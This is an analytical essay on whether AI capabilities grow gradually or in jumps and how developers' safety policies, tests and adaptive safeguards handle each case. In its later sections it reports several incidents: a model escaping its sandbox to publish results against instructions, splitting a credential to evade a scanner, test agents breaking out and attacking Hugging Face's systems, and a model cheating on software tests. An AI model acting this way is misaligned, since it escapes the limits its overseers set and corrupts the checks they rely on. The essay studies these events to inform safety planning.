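Shah and colleagues assume approximate continuity, meaning no large jumps in general capability while inputs rise gradually. Google DeepMind's safeguards therefore only have to withstand abilities that could plausibly appear over the next few increases in scale, and the company can leave anything stronger for later. For example, if staff can forecast roughly when models will become good at hacking, they can improve misuse detection before then. They can also strengthen the sealed environments in which models run before any model can copy its own weights out.

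Without such forecasts, the company would need wider safety margins. It could respond to an occasional surprise with an emergency effort, but Shah and colleagues think that relying on such efforts routinely would take too many resources, and that protecting against completely unpredictable growth would take more than the company could spare. They expect that they would have missed some major problem if a single step led from present chatbots to a system that made all human labour obsolete.

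They can tolerate sudden gains under three conditions:

- **Not too large.** A model doesn't go from failing a task completely to performing it reliably in one step.
- **Not too frequent.** Surprises are rare enough that the company can afford to deal with each one.
- **Not too general.** The gain is confined to a narrow ability.

The first condition matters because the harms that most concern Google DeepMind involve complex plans, and a model that often fails at one step will rarely finish such a plan. The third matters because other weaknesses hold back a model with one outstanding skill. A model that suddenly became excellent at finding software flaws would still struggle to run a long attack if it kept losing track of what it had done.

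The assumption of gradual growth still allows capabilities to grow very fast in calendar time if AI systems automate AI research. In that case, Shah and colleagues expect to need AI systems for safety work too, so that preparation speeds up along with the danger. This works only if AI labour is as useful for safety as for building better models and the developer can trust it. Even then, AI systems might write monitoring software in an afternoon while hospitals still took months to install software fixes.

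### The evidence for continuity

Shah and colleagues support their assumption with four claims. The first is that large jumps are rare in any technology that many people are working hard to improve. Such work divides into many smaller problems. When one is solved, the unsolved ones usually limit the value of the solution, and when several solutions can replace one another, their separate advances average out. Grace and colleagues searched the historical record and found several cases in which one advance equalled more than a century of earlier progress, but they still concluded that the base rate for such a jump in AI was relatively low.

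Even if abrupt growth has a low base rate, a developer may have reason to abandon a safeguard tailored to gradual growth. In the invented example that included an irreversible catastrophe, a 1.3% chance of abrupt growth was enough.

The second claim is that scores on broad sets of tests seldom jump. In one study, researchers predicted aggregate scores after a tenfold increase in computation with errors of up to 20 percentage points. In another, researchers used a twentieth of a model's computation to predict its average error rate across 17 tasks to within one point. A third group found that something like general competence rises smoothly across a 100,000-fold range of computation. These results support the assumption, but the first study's margin of error is wide. A developer that forecasts a score of 50% for a model that then scores 70% may have planned for a noticeably weaker model.

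The fourth claim is that none of the specific mechanisms people have proposed for a future jump looks likely. Shah and colleagues take threshold effects most seriously, since reasoning that becomes coherent enough might unlock many abilities at once. Asking a model to reason step by step, for instance, starts to help only above a certain model size, but that size is the point at which one smoothly improving method overtakes another. They don't rule out a new training technique that is much better from the start, and they say a wholly different approach to AI would require them to rethink their strategy.

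The third claim, about narrow abilities, is the most disputed.

### Are sudden abilities an artefact of measurement?

In 2022, Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent" for abilities that were absent in small language models but present in large ones, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small models. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that most of the apparent jumps came from how researchers scored the tests, many of which gave no credit for partly right answers.

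Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and each step succeeds or fails independently. If the chance of getting each step right is *s*, the chance of completing the task is *s*^10.

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When an AI's success rate on individual steps rises steadily from 50% to 99%, someone who scores only completed tasks sees almost no improvement until the per-step rate reaches about 80%, and then a steep rise.

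Shah and colleagues find that dramatic jumps are rare even on tests of the second kind. Most reported jumps are 50 percentage points or less, and they found only a few in which performance went from chance to above 90%. Two of these were GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic word problems and GPT-4 on a test that researchers had chosen because larger models did poorly on it. In both cases, the newer model had used roughly ten times as much computation as the older one, or more, so models of intermediate size might have shown gradual improvement.

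They also concede that the measurement argument may not help them much. A developer usually cares whether a model can finish the whole task, because a thief gains nothing from nine-tenths of a working attack. Researchers may also find the smooth measure only after the jump, when they know what to look for. The table supports both sides, since the underlying skill improves gradually but the dangerous ability still arrives fast. The gradual measure is useful to a developer that was already tracking it, because 80% success on single steps is a sign that the model is close to completing whole tasks.

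Most studies of emergence vary the size of the model but keep the surrounding software and instructions fixed. Better software can also raise a model's abilities, at little cost. If an outsider discovers such an improvement after release, many users gain access to abilities that the developer never tested.

### Testing the three conditions against 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score in December 2024 was 142.3, for OpenAI's o1. The best score was 150 in August 2025, for GPT-5, and Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) lists 167 for that model. Another Epoch page from the same month puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was about 16 points a year.

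This is decent evidence on the third condition. If abilities had jumped across the board during those two years, the best score would have risen above its trend line, and it didn't. But an average can obscure a spike in one ability. The index also measures capability over time, whereas approximate continuity is about capability relative to inputs. Developers disclose too little about their computation and research effort for outsiders to test that relationship directly.

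Growth has also sped up before. Epoch estimates that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, so a developer that had fixed its testing schedule in 2023 would have found nearly twice the usual gain between tests. Progress in Anthropic's own models may have accelerated more recently. Drawing on internal evidence that no public index includes, METR later estimated that these models have been gaining points at 1.9 times the earlier rate.

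ARC-AGI-3 gives a very different picture. It is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, has published these best scores:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The scores come from the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*, *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, all published in 2026. A developer that checked only in March and September would have seen AI go from very poor to fairly good. With the July result included, neither step goes from complete failure to reliable success, so the first condition still holds, but barely. The three scores are for models from two companies, and they don't show how far either company's newest model was ahead of its previous one.

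How steep the rise looks depends partly on the scale. If the score is treated as a chance of success, the odds grew about 86-fold between March and July and nearly fourfold in the next six weeks, or roughly two and a half to three times a month in both periods. On that scale, progress was fast but fairly even. But this is the kind of smooth measure that people find afterwards. In March there was only one score, close to zero, which was not enough to show a trend.

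GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles. On the same day, it scored 99.9% on another harness, which had features OpenAI designed to manage the model's working memory. The model was the same, so the 37-point difference came from the software. This supports the worry about improvements after release, because a developer that tested only with ordinary software could badly underestimate what a skilled user could do with the same model.

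ARC-AGI-3 measures one kind of problem-solving, and a high score doesn't mean that a model is dangerous. Its designers chose puzzles that existing models failed, which guaranteed low scores at first, and scores often rise steeply on tests built this way. Together with the Epoch index, the result is consistent with a narrow surprise during steady general growth, which Google DeepMind says it can handle. Neither measure helps much with the second condition, which concerns whether surprises are too frequent. Judging that would require a record of every forecast developers made about dangerous abilities and a count of how many were badly wrong.

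### OpenAI and learning from release

According to OpenAI's March 2025 web page *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company used to expect a discontinuous moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

OpenAI draws opposite policies from the discontinuous and continuous views of AI progress. In its view, if progress is discontinuous, today's systems are useful mainly for practice, and a developer should treat them with more caution than their abilities seem to justify. OpenAI says it took this approach in 2019, when it at first withheld its language model GPT-2 for fear of malicious use. If progress is continuous, the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the present one. Releasing models then helps safety, because users find misuses and flaws that the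 company missed, and society has time to adapt. OpenAI calls this policy iterative deployment.

Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led policy research at OpenAI, objected publicly that the company was rewriting its history. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, sharing what it learned at each stage. He argued that this was fully consistent with iterative deployment and had not depended on expecting a discontinuous leap. The caution proved unnecessary, but he did not think this made it disproportionate given what people knew in early 2019. He was more worried that OpenAI was shifting the burden of proof, so that anyone who wanted to delay a release would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

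In Brundage's account, the GPT-2 release was an adaptive safeguard with few drawbacks. OpenAI began with a small version and released larger ones as no evidence of serious misuse emerged. This approach is reasonable whether capabilities grow gradually or abruptly, as long as the first version is too weak to do great harm. OpenAI presented caution and learning as products of rival forecasts, which made them look harder to combine than they are.

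A different criticism concerns the word "continuous". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, which gives its author's view and not necessarily the institute's, points out that forecasters usually call progress continuous when it follows the trend they would have extrapolated. Continuous progress in this sense can still be fast. OpenAI expects AI's effects to start transforming the world within a few years, and expects the world afterwards to differ from today's more than today's does from the 1500s. If change on that scale comes quickly, it may be unmanageable even if it was predictable.

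The objection is strong. Learning from a release takes calendar time, but Google DeepMind says explicitly that its assumption concerns inputs rather than calendar time, and OpenAI doesn't say which it means. Suppose a developer needs three months to learn something useful from a released model. On the earlier invented scale, where each doubling of inputs adds one point of capability, the newest model will by then be half a point ahead of the released one if inputs double every six months, and three points ahead if they double every month.

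Learning from releases also requires that people can recover from the mistakes. The MIRI essay argues that scientific honour doesn't oblige anyone to run an experiment that is likely to kill everyone. Small steps make a fatal release less likely, but they don't guarantee that a survivable failure will come first as a warning.

OpenAI combines release with other safeguards. It says that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones, and that it layers several defences so that an accident would require all of them to fail. It also foresees models whose dangers outweigh their benefits. It might test such a model in a secure setting, limit it to trusted users, or release only tools the model had developed. These measures depend less on gradual growth, provided that OpenAI recognises such a model before releasing it.

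### Anthropic's changing schedule

Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. The early versions tied testing partly to inputs. Under the first, from September 2023, the company would test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective computation, which is computation adjusted for better algorithms. It would also test every three months to catch gains from better tools and from fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. As a safety buffer, the warning tests were to be easy enough that any model failing them would still be at least a sixfold increase in effective computation away from the dangerous level.

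The rule depended on continuity because the buffer was only slightly larger than the testing interval. On the invented scale, the testing interval, a fourfold increase, is 2 points, and the buffer, a sixfold increase, is about 2.6. In the worst case, a model narrowly misses the warning level at one test and gains 2 points before the next, which leaves it 0.6 of a point short of the dangerous level. If a new training method adds another point between those tests, the model passes the dangerous level before anyone tests it.

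A rule like this works well for fast growth, because tests come more often when computation grows faster, but it works badly for a leap. This is because staff have to estimate how much ordinary computation a new training method is worth to count it towards effective computation, and they can do that reliably only after measuring a model that uses the method.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the second main version, kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the time limit, so that the company would carry out a full assessment after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods, rather than three. The policy still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. If a model needed stronger safeguards that weren't ready, version 2.2, from May 2025, required the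 company to act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime.

The policy changed fundamentally with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The current text is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and its riskiest internal ones. It also publishes a separate analysis in two cases:

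- when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public
- within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has analysed

Anthropic's main provisions no longer tie this work to a fixed increase in computation. They retain a calendar and triggers that depend on the company's own judgement that a model is well beyond the last one. These rules cover publishing, and Anthropic may test its models far more often, but outsiders can hold it only to the published schedule. If inputs doubled every month, models would gain three to six points between regular reports.

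Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards the model will then need. It therefore asks for a strong argument that a model is safe instead of a fixed list of measures. This approach adapts more easily to unexpected abilities but gives outsiders less to check. The company also no longer promises to meet its strictest standards if other developers don't, because a pause by one developer could let the least careful ones determine how fast AI development moves.

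One threshold in the new policy directly concerns how capability grows. Anthropic will treat its models as having automated AI research if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It will also do so if overall capability starts improving twice as fast and automation is plausibly a substantial cause, in a way that seems likely to speed progress further. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if effective computation normally grows ninefold in a year, the threshold is 81-fold growth. On the invented scale, the gain between reports six months apart would rise from about 1.6 points to 3.2.

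METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent acceleration, which METR tentatively attributes mostly to AI help, is very close to this threshold. The estimate doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed it, because METR may have used a different baseline from the policy's. The policy compares the present rate with both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much AI help.

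This kind of threshold can detect acceleration that builds up over several models. It is poorly suited to detecting a single leap, because nobody can estimate a rate of progress from one model. By the time the company can confirm the leap with two or three more models, it may already be using them.

### Testing before anyone notices a jump

In December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI used 65 criteria to compare the written policies of 12 AI companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

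One criterion was how often a company commits to testing its models. Anthropic scored 100% because it specified testing intervals in both time and computation. Naver, a South Korean company, scored 90% for committing to test every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. Seven of the 12 companies scored 10% or less.

Google DeepMind was one of the seven. It commits to a risk assessment before it first releases a new model externally, and to another for a later version that has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. It may also run its early warning tests more often if progress seems to be outpacing its safety margin. Stelling and colleagues object that the frequency of testing shouldn't depend on noticing a jump in capability, because by then the jump may be too large for the safeguards to handle. Google DeepMind does run routine benchmarks to look for such changes,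 but these may miss a narrow dangerous ability, and a company that expects gradual growth has less reason to look for one.

The objection now also applies partly to Anthropic. The company received full marks for a rule it has since replaced with a reporting schedule and its own judgement of what counts as significantly more capable.

A fixed schedule has both benefits and drawbacks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which considers when outside reviewers should examine a developer, notes that regular reviews don't rely on anyone deciding that another is due, and that they show whether the company has corrected earlier weaknesses. But they may come at the wrong time, and a company that knows the date can tidy its documents and coach its staff. Reviews triggered by an agreed event can come when they are most needed, if the developer reports the event. Some proposed events, such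 as a major increase in capability, raise the same difficulty as Google DeepMind's rule. Others don't, because a company knows without testing that it has given a model new tools or more computing time to think, or loosened its permissions. A third option is an unannounced review within an agreed period. A developer could use all three, with the schedule guaranteeing a minimum number of reviews.

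Google DeepMind and OpenAI both rely on users to reveal abilities that the companies have missed, but this kind of testing is only useful if someone is looking for the right thing. None of the 12 companies scored above 10% for committing to search for kinds of risk it hadn't already listed, and nine scored 10% or less for having a process to identify new kinds after release. An unexpected risk outside the usual categories of cyberattack, weapons and loss of control could reach millions of users without anyone at the company being responsible for recognising it.

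The policies also described safeguards for the next level of danger in much more detail than those for the level after it.

| Company | More detailed | Vague or missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security for models with "High" capability | Security for models with "Critical" capability |
| Anthropic, before version 3 | Measures for the second of its safety levels | Only intended outcomes for the third level, and no security standard for the fourth |
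| G42, an Emirati company | Protections against misuse at its first three levels | Protections against misuse at the fourth |

Stelling and colleagues graded documents rather than conduct, so a company may have prepared more or less than it published. Leaving plans for the highest capability level until later makes sense while growth is gradual, because staff can learn from each model what the next will need, and detailed plans for a system nobody has seen might be wrong. If a model jumped from below "High" to "Critical" between two tests, OpenAI's staff would have to work out how to secure it while it was already running on the company's computers.

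## Can a safeguard wait for a warning?

OpenAI was in a similar position in August 2026. A few days of tests suggested a large advance in the hacking ability of Astra, a model still in development that OpenAI released the next month as GPT-6 Astra. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it said so the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet the security requirements for a model at that level and began tightening its controls.

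OpenAI's controls on Astra were an adaptive safeguard, and this time the warning came early enough for staff to act on it.

### Agreeing on the response in advance

Developers usually write adaptive safeguards as if-then commitments. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023. He is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

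His main example is a model that could advise someone on making a weapon of mass destruction. He imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The "if", which he calls a tripwire, is that the model's advice would give this person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. The developer may then release the model only in a form that reliably prevents even a determined user from getting such advice. It must also store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do both shouldn't release or even keep the model.

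People who disagree about how AI will develop can accept the same rule tying safeguards to test results. Someone who expects a dangerous ability soon can expect strong safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never come expects to pay for little more than the tests. But they may disagree about whether the tests will give enough notice.

The most informative test would be to give novices the model and a laboratory and see how far they got, using a harmless substitute for the weapon. That is slow and expensive, so developers mostly use quicker tests, such as biology questions, that are easier than the real task. A model that fails the easy test almost certainly can't do the hard task. A model that passes might still fail the hard task, but the developer can no longer rule the ability out. Karnofsky suggests that commitments can take effect at that point, which leaves a buffer before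 the model becomes dangerous. A wider buffer means earlier warnings but also more false alarms.

### Where the warning time goes

Warning time runs from the first detectable sign of danger to the moment when the stronger safeguard must be working. In that time, the developer has to reach its next test, staff have to read the result and accept it, and engineers have to put the safeguard in place.

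Suppose the sign appears two points below the dangerous level on the invented scale used earlier. Each doubling of inputs adds one point, so the warning time is two doublings. Reading a test result takes one month, and installing the safeguard takes three. The sign is equally likely to appear at any moment between two tests.

| Inputs double every | Warning time | Chance of acting in time with half-yearly tests | Chance with monthly tests |
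|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 months | 100% | 100% |
| 3 months | 6 months | 33% | 100% |
| 1 month | 2 months | 0% | 0% |

In the middle row, the warning time is six months and staff need four of them after the test, so a test has to take place within two months of the sign. Monthly tests are frequent enough for this. They don't help in the last row, where the warning time is two months and staff still need four, so the developer would have to build the stronger safeguard beforehand. Monthly tests would then be enough if staff could read the result in a week and switch the safeguard on in another week.

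Building the safeguard early costs money even if no one switches it on, so the developer gives up part of what it would save by waiting. If capability rises by more than two points in one step, this calculation leaves no warning time. The developer's remaining protection is to test each new version before giving it to users or connecting it to anything important.

### How reliable must the warning be?

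The original loss table can include an adaptive safeguard. Let *d* be the probability that, if growth is abrupt, the warning comes in time. The adaptive safeguard loses 12 points if growth is gradual, slightly more than the safeguard tailored to that path, because the developer has to pay for monitoring. If growth is abrupt, it loses 35 points when the warning comes in time and 100 when it doesn't. Its expected loss on the abrupt path is therefore:

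35*d* + 100(1 − *d*) = 100 − 65*d*

| Safeguard | Loss if growth is gradual | Expected loss if growth is abrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 20 | 45 |
| Adaptive, *d* = 50% | 12 | 67.5 |
| Adaptive, *d* = 70% | 12 | 54.5 |
| Adaptive, *d* = 90% | 12 | 41.5 |

The adaptive safeguard does better than the robust one on both paths only if *d* is above about 85%. A developer who applies either minimax rule to expected losses would also switch to the adaptive safeguard at that figure. A stricter planner might treat a late warning as a separate path. The adaptive safeguard's largest loss would then be 100 however good the tests were, so a planner using minimax loss would always reject it.

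A developer willing to put a probability on abrupt growth can accept less reliable warnings. If that probability is 50%, the adaptive safeguard has a lower expected loss than the robust one when *d* is above about 72%. At 20%, *d* need only be above about 35%. The threshold rises again when abrupt growth is very unlikely, reaching about 58% at a probability of 5%, because the main alternative is then the gradual-growth safeguard and monitoring has to prevent more loss than it adds.

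False alarms weaken the case for waiting. Suppose tightening controls unnecessarily adds another 30 points of loss on the gradual path. If the chance of a false alarm is about 27%, the adaptive safeguard's expected loss on that path rises to 20, the same as the robust safeguard's. A developer that widens its buffer to raise *d* may cause more false alarms and so lose the adaptive safeguard's advantage.

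The possibility of a permanent catastrophe raises the required value of *d* much more. In the earlier version of the example, the chance of catastrophe under abrupt growth was 10% with the gradual-growth safeguard and 1% with the abrupt-growth one. Suppose the adaptive safeguard has the 1% chance when the warning comes in time and the 10% chance when it doesn't. If abrupt growth has a 20% chance, the adaptive safeguard is now the best choice only if *d* exceeds about 85%, instead of 35%.

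### Warnings that worked in 2026

In February, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cyber capability, and on 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a routine release in July. OpenAI treated all three models in that family as High in both cyber and biological capability, and had safeguards for that level ready at launch.

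OpenAI took days to read Astra's result, then spent another 25 days gathering evidence before it declared the model Critical. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but staff worried that its training data had included those flaws, so they built a new test from 20 recent ones. Experts also had the model attack a well-protected browser and operating system. If OpenAI had waited for this evidence before pausing anything, Astra would have spent those 25 days under controls meant for a weaker model.

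The tests were only part of the reason OpenAI's work on safeguards became urgent that month. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face incident, in which other OpenAI agents had broken into an outside company's systems. OpenAI was probably quicker to believe the next bad result because one of its own evaluations had just caused a real attack.

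OpenAI's tests before internal release failed to catch problems in another model, which it had trained to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes two incidents. In one, staff told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions were to publish them on a public website. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and published the results. In the other, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model split the credential in two and rejoined the pieces while its program was running. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met such obstacles.

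OpenAI found these problems by giving a limited group access to the model and monitoring the model's actions. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. Monitored use gave a warning that the earlier tests had not, but only once the model had taken the unwanted actions. OpenAI quickly withdrew the public posting, but other people had already copied the method. Although the copying did no obvious harm, stolen model weights would be just as hard to get back.

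### Tests that ran out of room

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, measures the length of the hacking tasks that AI models can complete by how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

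Suppose an official planned to strengthen the country's defences before task length grew fourfold. The official would have expected 16 months under the first estimate and just over nine under the second. The newer models may mean the time is even shorter, but AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

One reason is that AISI's tests had become too easy. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a tight cap on how much text it could process. AISI also found that a later version of Mythos Preview did better than the one it tested first, and was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks on company networks. Testing a model only once may therefore miss a jump in a later version.

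METR had a similar problem with software tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks in its suite were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, and Mythos Preview had already scored at least 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating unusually often, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate for the model depended almost entirely on how it counted those attempts.

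| Treatment of cheating | Length of task completed half the time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, relying on other scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well have been right. But using a trend to infer that a new model is not far ahead of the last one assumes that growth is gradual, which is what a warning test is supposed to check.

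METR updated its measure in November, five months later. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new version includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. It also showed weaknesses in the models. For instance, models designed new AI tests, but METR's staff found none of them useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure, even with better tasks.

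The old tests may also have given false alarms. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work, which is messier. He cites OpenAI's internal data, which show that the length of real research tasks AI could reliably complete grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If he is right, a trigger based on benchmark task length could go off years early. His argument probably applies less to hacking, since a break-in either works or doesn't, although AISI notes that its simulated networks had no active defenders.

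### Reading and accepting a result

Outside review adds further delay. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two rounds of risk assessment in 2026, from February to March and from August to October. At AISI's February rate, the length of hacking task that models could complete would have roughly doubled between the two rounds.

It can also take a long time to establish that growth has sped up. Anthropic's faster growth began in about October 2025, but METR did not publish its study until 5 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic had already published a lower estimate, of 1.7 times the earlier rate. Even after METR's study, researchers at both organisations were still unsure how to interpret the data.

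It was also unclear whether the result counted as a warning. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. People could accept METR's figure and still disagree with her, because the baselines may not have matched.

None of this gives a number for *d*, because there are only a few cases and the companies chose most of what outsiders know about them. The warnings that worked also came while general capability was growing steadily on Epoch's index, whereas *d* is the chance of a timely warning if growth is abrupt. A leap is especially likely to carry a model past the hardest tasks in a test suite, so *d* is probably lower than the success rate of warnings in 2026.

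For hacking ability, at a company that tests its models during development, a *d* above roughly 35% seems plausible, but one above 85% does not. A developer who puts the chance of abrupt growth at 20% and considers only recoverable losses would then be justified in waiting. For AI that speeds up AI research, where the evidence took about a year to reach the public, even 35% may be too high.

The answer also depends on how long the safeguard takes to put in place. OpenAI could pause some work on Astra almost immediately, but hardening its training systems after the Hugging Face incident took two weeks, and it did not restart its largest paused training run until 28 August. A developer can wait for a warning before starting a measure that takes an hour, but it has to start one that takes months well before the warning appears.

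### Should the response be automatic?

Sarma and colleagues at RAND caution against tripwires that set off automatic responses. AI systems have passed professional examinations, outgrown benchmarks meant to last years and gained users very quickly, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute what they mean when a model crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. The researchers use their own triggers only as prompts to rethink a plan, and they add that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative abilities emerge in the late 2020s.

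*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, draws the opposite lesson from similar history. It imagines a 2020 commitment to pause if AI showed apparent deception or pretended to share its developers' aims. AI models have since done or nearly done these things, so the post argues that companies should pause now, as if they had made that commitment. But this argument relies on hindsight, since anyone can now choose a threshold that models have already crossed. People in 2020 might equally have chosen a threshold that turned out to be harmless to cross.

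Both arguments use thresholds that nobody had promised to act on. They show that milestones alone don't change behaviour, but they provide little evidence about whether commitments do. OpenAI had defined its Critical level in writing, and it paused work within a day of deciding that it could not rule that level out. One case is weak evidence, particularly so soon after a real attack, but this one does involve a commitment.

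Supporters of fixed triggers worry mainly about what happens without them. Mengesha and colleagues argue that commercial pressure to keep up with rivals tends to defeat voluntary restraint when nobody verifies or enforces it. Managers with a finished model and a competitor about to launch can always ask for one more test before they accept a bad result. They have less room to do so if the company has already agreed what the result will mean. Mengesha and colleagues also acknowledge that disputes over thresholds can block action, as they have in climate negotiations, and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one.

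A written trigger doesn't remove the pressure, because the company can rewrite it, as Anthropic did in 2026. Karnofsky never expected voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and thought regulation would have to replace those commitments. In the meantime, he accepted escape clauses, which free a developer from its promise if a rival that has made no such promise is close to overtaking it. These clauses make the promise easier to give, but they can cancel it during a race, when the public most needs it.

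Companies also word their commitments loosely. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" even for decisions as important as pausing development, and often could not tell who had the final say. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine gives developers some reason to make their triggers vaguer.

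Much of the disagreement is about what to do while a result is in dispute, and a developer can settle that in advance by committing to a response. In the invented example, tightening controls loses 30 points if the alarm is false and saves 65 if it is true. The developer should therefore tighten them whenever the chance that the alarm is true exceeds 30/95, or about 32%, rather than wait until the danger is more likely than not. The automatic tightening can be temporary, with people free to relax the controls once they understand the result, which partly answers RAND's objection. Someone without a stake in the launch should make that decision, but seven of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues examined scored zero for involving internal auditors.

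## Which AI safeguards hold on either path?

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability in an environment it had cut off from the internet. The models escaped, took over part of OpenAI's research systems, and broke into those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. That model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, an ordinary OpenAI product, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

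OpenAI had relied on containment, but many AI agents that were meant to be isolated from each other shared an internal service. They used it to pass messages to one another and to reach the internet, so one weakness let them bypass both the separation between agents and the barrier to internet access. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the incident showed isolation alone could not contain highly capable models.

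A developer deciding which safeguards to add can assess each one's benefits and drawbacks under both gradual and abrupt capability growth. Containment alone had just failed against a model no bigger than one already on sale, so there was little reason to expect it to work after a sudden jump in capability.

### Four layers and three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company now combines four layers of protection:

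- alignment, which means training a model to behave as its developers intend
- security and sandboxing, which limit the files, tools and networks a model can reach
- blocking safeguards, which check users' requests and the model's actions and stop dangerous ones
- monitoring and response, in which software and staff look for unusual behaviour, investigate it and intervene

If one layer fails, another should prevent the harm, reduce it or alert someone who can. OpenAI relies on different layers as a model moves through three stages, and the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move.

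| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, for real work outside isolation | Alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers | Alignment, blocking safeguards and later investigation of misuse |

During research, OpenAI doesn't yet count on alignment to prevent harm. It trains its most capable models without live internet access, behind three barriers. A sandbox limits what the model may do, a virtual machine separates the job from the computer it runs on, and a boundary around the whole group of computers blocks internet access. If a model gets online anyway, monitors alert security staff and pause the work automatically.

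OpenAI needed those monitors on 20 September, when an agent in a training run exploited a configuration error and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent places.

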